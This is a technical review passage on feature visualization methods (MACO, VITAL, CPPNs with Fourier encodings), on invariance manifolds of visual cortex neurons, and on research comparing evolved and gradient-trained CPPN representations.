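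Their alternative, MAgnitude Constrained Optimization (MACO), fixes the strength of each wave at its average over a set of photographs and optimizes only the phases, which determine where the waves' crests fall. This halves the number of parameters. Like a CPPN, MACO restricts the images it can produce, but it gives every image a natural amount of fine detail instead of favouring smooth ones. Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), uses MACO to picture concepts extracted from a network's activations.

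Fel and colleagues compared pixel, Fourier and MACO images on three networks. Other classifiers recognized the intended class more often in MACO images than in Fourier images. Among images made with a ResNet, for example, VGG16 correctly classified 90% of the MACO images and 20% of the Fourier images.

A study with 174 participants tested whether feature visualizations helped people predict a network's behaviour. Each person saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and chose the one they thought would activate a given output unit more. Participants who had seen MACO images did significantly better than those who had seen Fourier images. There was no significant difference between participants who had seen Fourier images and those who had seen none.

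*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) describes better results from optimizing Fourier coefficients, including recognizable ladybirds, butterflies and pineapples, for three convolutional networks and a ViT. The ViT's images were more diffuse, which Zhu and Cangelosi attribute to the way the network combines information from the whole image, but Fel and colleagues' findings suggest that the parameterization could be partly responsible. Zhu and Cangelosi judged the images by eye, so their results are inconclusive.

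Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, no longer maximize an activation. Their method makes the activations in several layers follow the same distribution as those produced by real reference images, such as photographs of the class. To test the results, they asked CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, to name the class:

| Source of images | Correct for ResNet50 | Correct for ViT-L-16 |
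|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| MACO | 12.9% | 3.9% |
| DeepInversion | 29.9% | Not tested |
| VITAL | 66.6% | 68.2% |
| Photographs | 69.1% | 64.8% |

In a study with 58 participants, people rated VITAL's images as closer to the class name or to reference photographs than images from DeepInversion, an older method that also matches statistics of a network's activations. They also described VITAL's images more accurately without any hint. However, VITAL makes its images using photographs that contain the object. *Feature Visualization* warns that when a method has strong knowledge of real images built in, it becomes unclear which parts of the result come from the network under study. A recognizable picture is therefore weaker evidence about a neuron when the method used photographs of the object to make it.

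Neither Fel and colleagues nor Görgün and colleagues included CPPN images in their benchmarks or human studies, so their results don't show whether CPPN images help people predict what a neuron responds to, or whether they help more than Fourier images. The weak result for Fourier images is a reason not to assume that CPPN images help.

Some of the distinctive look of CPPN images comes from the CPPN itself. Nguyen and colleagues found a sign of this when they retrained AlexNet with their evolved images as an additional class. The retrained network assigned 45 of 70 Picbreeder images to that class, although people had bred those images for different purposes. So smooth curves and glowing colours in a CPPN visualization may reveal little about the target neuron.

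A researcher could separate the channel's influence on the images from the CPPN's by visualizing the same channel with several CPPNs and with a Fourier parameterization. A motif that appears in all the images is more likely to reflect the channel than one that appears only in the CPPN images. Comparing the activations would show whether the CPPN's restrictions prevent strong responses. Later work on models of the visual cortex made such a comparison with pixel-optimized images.

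## What later research did with CPPNs trained by gradient descent

The comparison came from neuroscientists who study single neurons in the visual cortex. They record how neurons respond to thousands of photographs, train a network to predict the responses, and then run feature visualization on that network. They call the resulting image the neuron's maximally exciting input (MEI) and usually make it by optimizing pixels.

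A single MEI doesn't fully describe what a neuron responds to, because many neurons respond equally strongly to a range of images. A neuron's invariance manifold is the continuous set of images that all drive it close to its maximum response. In *Learning Invariance Manifolds of Visual Sensory Neurons* (2022), Baroni, Bashiri and colleagues drew on *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* and trained one CPPN to generate the whole set.

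### Why blending two images fails

The standard example is the complex cell, which Hubel and Wiesel described in 1962 in the primary visual cortex (V1). It responds most strongly to a Gabor pattern, a patch of parallel stripes that fades out towards the edges. A simple cell responds only when the bright and dark stripes are in particular positions, but a complex cell responds equally well wherever they are within the patch. The position of the stripes, measured as an angle, is called the phase, and a shift of 180 degrees swaps bright and dark.

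A Gabor pattern with phase φ is a mixture of two patterns, A and B, that lie a quarter of a cycle apart:

I(φ) = cos φ · A + sin φ · B.

A common model of a complex cell measures how well an image matches A and B and adds the squares of the two results. The response to I(φ), as a fraction of its maximum, is cos²φ + sin²φ, which equals 1 for every phase.

Mixing the opposite patterns A and −A in the proportions 1 − t and t gives (1 − 2t) · A, and the response is (1 − 2t)². The response falls from 1 at t = 0 to 0.25 at t = 0.25, and to 0 at the midpoint, where the stripes cancel and leave a flat image. The invariance manifold is a circle, and the straight line between two opposite points passes through its centre.

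Earlier methods optimized several images for a neuron and rewarded differences between them. Baroni and colleagues point out that this finds points on the manifold but not the path that connects them.

### An extra input for the CPPN

Baroni and colleagues gave the CPPN a third input, z, which has the same value at every point of a picture:

(x, y, z) → brightness.

Changing z produces a different picture from the same weights. For a circular manifold, z is an angle and the network receives cos z and sin z, so 0 and 360 degrees give the same picture. The network has eight hidden layers, like the 2018 CPPN, but only 15 units in each.

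The coordinates first pass through the random Fourier encoding that Tancik and colleagues tested. Here it uses ten random frequencies, so the network receives 20 numbers instead of two. The spread of the frequencies controls how fine the stripes in the picture tend to be.

For each value of z, training tries to raise the score

α/α_MEI + c · log(N/F).

Here α is the model neuron's response to the picture and α_MEI is its response to the pixel-optimized MEI. The second part is a contrastive term, which rewards a picture for resembling pictures with nearby values of z and differing from those with distant values. N is the average of exp(s/τ) over the nearby pictures, and F is the same average over the distant ones. The similarity s is 1 for identical patterns and −1 for opposite ones. The constant c sets the strength of the term, and τ sets its sensitivity to similarity.

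If every z gives the same picture, N equals F and the logarithm is zero. For a complex cell, the CPPN can raise the term without lowering the response by giving each z a different phase. With 20 evenly spaced phases and τ = 1, the logarithm is about 1. For a simple cell, changing the phase lowers the response, so the two parts of the score conflict.

Training averages the score over a grid of z values and shifts the grid randomly at each step, so it also covers the values between grid points. Every picture gets the same average brightness and contrast before it reaches the model neuron. Otherwise the CPPN could raise the response simply by increasing the contrast.

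### Tests on simulated and recorded neurons

Baroni and colleagues first used simulated neurons with known manifolds. With a circular z, the CPPN recovered every phase for a complex cell and every orientation for an orientation-invariant cell almost perfectly. When z ran along a line, the CPPN covered only half of the complex cell's phases, because the contrastive term pushes the two ends of the line apart and covering every phase would bring them back together.

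They also tried two extra inputs at once. For a simple cell, the CPPN produced the same Gabor pattern whatever the values of these inputs. For a neuron invariant to both phase and orientation, one input came to control phase and the other orientation when τ was 0.3, but with τ = 10 the CPPN found only the phase invariance. The CPPN may therefore miss an invariance that a neuron has.

The final test used a model of 458 V1 neurons recorded in two macaques. For the neurons that a separate index had identified as complex cells, the CPPN generated Gabor patterns whose phase changed with z. This only confirmed a known property in real data.

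### Comparing neurons by changing the coordinates

Bashiri, Baroni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning and Aligning Single-Neuron Invariance Manifolds in Visual Cortex*, extended the method to compare neurons with one another. They call the CPPN an implicit neural representation (INR), the general name later given to networks that map coordinates to signal values. Their network has four hidden layers of 50 units and a single circular z.

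Their training rule shows how much activation is lost by using a CPPN instead of pixels. For simulated neurons, training ended only when the pictures averaged at least 99% of the response to the pixel-optimized MEI. For macaque neurons, the average had to reach 90%, with no picture below 85%. The CPPN's pictures therefore fell short by at most about a tenth of the response on average, even though they had to vary. Longer training might have narrowed this gap.

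The result may not hold for Lucid's CPPN, which has no Fourier encoding. Most of these V1 neurons also respond best to simple striped patterns, which a Fourier encoding makes easy to draw.

Two neurons can share an invariance but respond to different parts of the visual field, or to patterns of different sizes and angles. To remove such differences, Bashiri and colleagues freeze the CPPN trained for one neuron and change only the coordinates that enter it:

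x′ = ax + by + e,
y′ = cx + dy + f.

Gradient ascent adjusts these six numbers to raise a second neuron's average response to the family of pictures. The transformation can move, rotate, stretch and slant the pictures. Because a CPPN calculates brightness from position, it can draw the transformed pictures directly, without the artifacts of resampling a pixel grid.

The result of the comparison depends on which neuron's pictures are shown to the other. A simple cell's one Gabor pattern, once aligned, strongly activates a complex cell. The complex cell's family of pictures activates the simple cell less on average, because it includes phases that do not activate it. Bashiri and colleagues tested every pair in both directions and grouped neurons whose pictures activated the others in similar ways.

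The method correctly sorted 36 simulated neurons into their six types, although the members of each type differed in position, size, angle and slant. It then sorted V1 neurons into five clusters, using the 100 neurons that the model predicted best. The two large clusters matched simple and complex cells. Neurons in the three smaller clusters preferred more complicated patterns, including checkerboard-like textures.

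Bashiri and colleagues chose the cut-off by looking at the pictures, so the number of clusters is partly a judgement. Runs from different random starts gave similar groupings, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.75, where 1 means identical groups and 0 means chance agreement. Every cluster included neurons from both monkeys.

Bashiri and colleagues also tested the pictures on a second model of the same neurons. On average, the pictures produced 89% of the response to pictures optimized for the second model. However, both models were trained on the same recordings and shared most of their architecture, so this test cannot detect errors in the data. Bashiri and colleagues acknowledge that the clusters could come from recording artifacts or from spike sorting, which assigns electrical signals to individual neurons. They call for closed-loop experiments, in which researchers show the generated pictures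 to the animal and record how its neurons respond.

The code is public under the name LAMINR. The V1 analysis took 15 to 20 minutes per neuron on an A100 GPU, or roughly 30 hours for all 100. The computation grows with the square of the number of neurons because the method compares every pair.

### What gradient training does inside a CPPN

Each hidden neuron in a CPPN computes a value at every position, so its output is also a picture. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares these pictures in evolved and gradient-trained networks that produce the same image, to study how each network builds it.

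The researchers started with three networks that people had bred on Picbreeder, which drew a skull, a butterfly and an apple. They converted each into an ordinary layered network that produces exactly the same picture. Then they replaced the weights with random ones and trained each network to copy its original picture by minimizing the squared error over 256 × 256 pixels. After 100,000 steps, the copies looked the same as the originals.

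The evolved skull network uses only 24 distinct hidden patterns. Left-right symmetry appears in its early layers and continues through the later ones, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the gradient-trained copy, many hidden patterns are irregular and full of fine detail, and the two halves of the skull match only in the final output.

Kumar and colleagues say the copy has a fractured entangled representation, while the evolved networks have a unified factored representation. The copy's representation is fractured because the network draws the two matching halves by separate means, and entangled because features that should vary independently affect one another.

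Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved skull, one weight opened the mouth and another made an eye wink. In the evolved apple, a single weight swung the stem from side to side. Changing a weight in the trained copies usually distorted the picture and broke its symmetry. They selected the published examples and judged them by eye, but released the full set.

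Kumar and colleagues used principal component analysis to check whether the trained networks contained the same orderly parts spread across combinations of neurons. This method recombines a layer's patterns into the ones that account for most of the variation. The recombined patterns were only slightly more orderly. Changing several weights together in random directions still distorted the picture, and networks that used only rectifiers had similar problems.

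The experiment does not isolate the cause, because the evolved networks differed from the trained ones in several ways. They started small and grew, people selected them at every step, and nobody set out to make a skull. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the order of discovery matters most, since symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before the skull did. The sample is also small and favours evolution, since it consists of three successful Picbreeder images.

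Kumar and colleagues suggest that large language models may have the same flaw, but their evidence is indirect. For example, GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake.

### Follow-up experiments

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, retrained each network on one part of its picture, such as the area around the skull's mouth, first towards an altered version and then back to the original. After each cycle, they measured the error in the rest of the picture. Over 30 cycles, the evolved networks preserved the rest much better than the gradient-trained networks.

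The evolved networks' advantage depended on how the image was altered. When the altered version had an X painted on one side of the skull, the evolved network also degraded badly. Most of the other altered versions were made by varying a weight in the evolved networks, which could have favoured those networks. But the evolved skull network also did better on two changes that Lehman and Stanley made with an image-editing model, although not every such change they tried worked equally well.

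Gradient descent can produce more orderly networks under some conditions. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) repeatedly removed neurons whose patterns nearly duplicated others in the same layer, then retrained the network. In one case this reduced the network from 5,477 weights to 343, and many of the remaining patterns were symmetric.

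Do and colleagues scored each network by changing every nonzero weight slightly and asking a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. The score peaked at a different number of layers for each picture. Networks pruned to the same size by three standard methods scored zero. The score is an imperfect measure of reusable parts, because a weight that barely affects the picture also passes the test.

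In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) changed the training objective by adding an autoencoder, a second network that compresses its input to a few numbers and tries to reconstruct the input from them. The CPPN had to copy the Picbreeder butterfly while keeping its own hidden patterns easy for the autoencoder to reconstruct. In successful runs, more of those patterns were symmetric, but the butterfly's body was slightly less accurate.

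The results varied with the random starting weights, and Sheppard and colleagues judged the CPPNs by eye. Their numerical evidence comes from a different task, in which a small transformer learned division modulo 97. The transformer generalized to unseen problems after a median of 8,000 steps with the best version of the added objective, compared with 98,000 steps without the objective.

### Blended weights and the alternative

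These findings are another reason to value the intermediate frames in Lucid's weight-blending animations only for their looks. Blending changes nearly all of the CPPN's weights at once. If changing even one weight tends to distort a gradient-trained picture, the frames between two visualizations are probably distorted too and don't show a meaningful midpoint between two features.

This is an inference, because none of these experiments blended the weights of two networks. Their CPPNs were also trained to reproduce given pictures, whereas a feature visualization can be any picture that activates its target. Lucid's training run is also much shorter. Its CPPNs may therefore be either more orderly or less orderly inside than the CPPN trained to reproduce the skull.

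Adding an extra input z to the CPPN is a better way to make a smooth sequence of images for one channel, because Baroni and colleagues train the CPPN to activate that channel all along the path.
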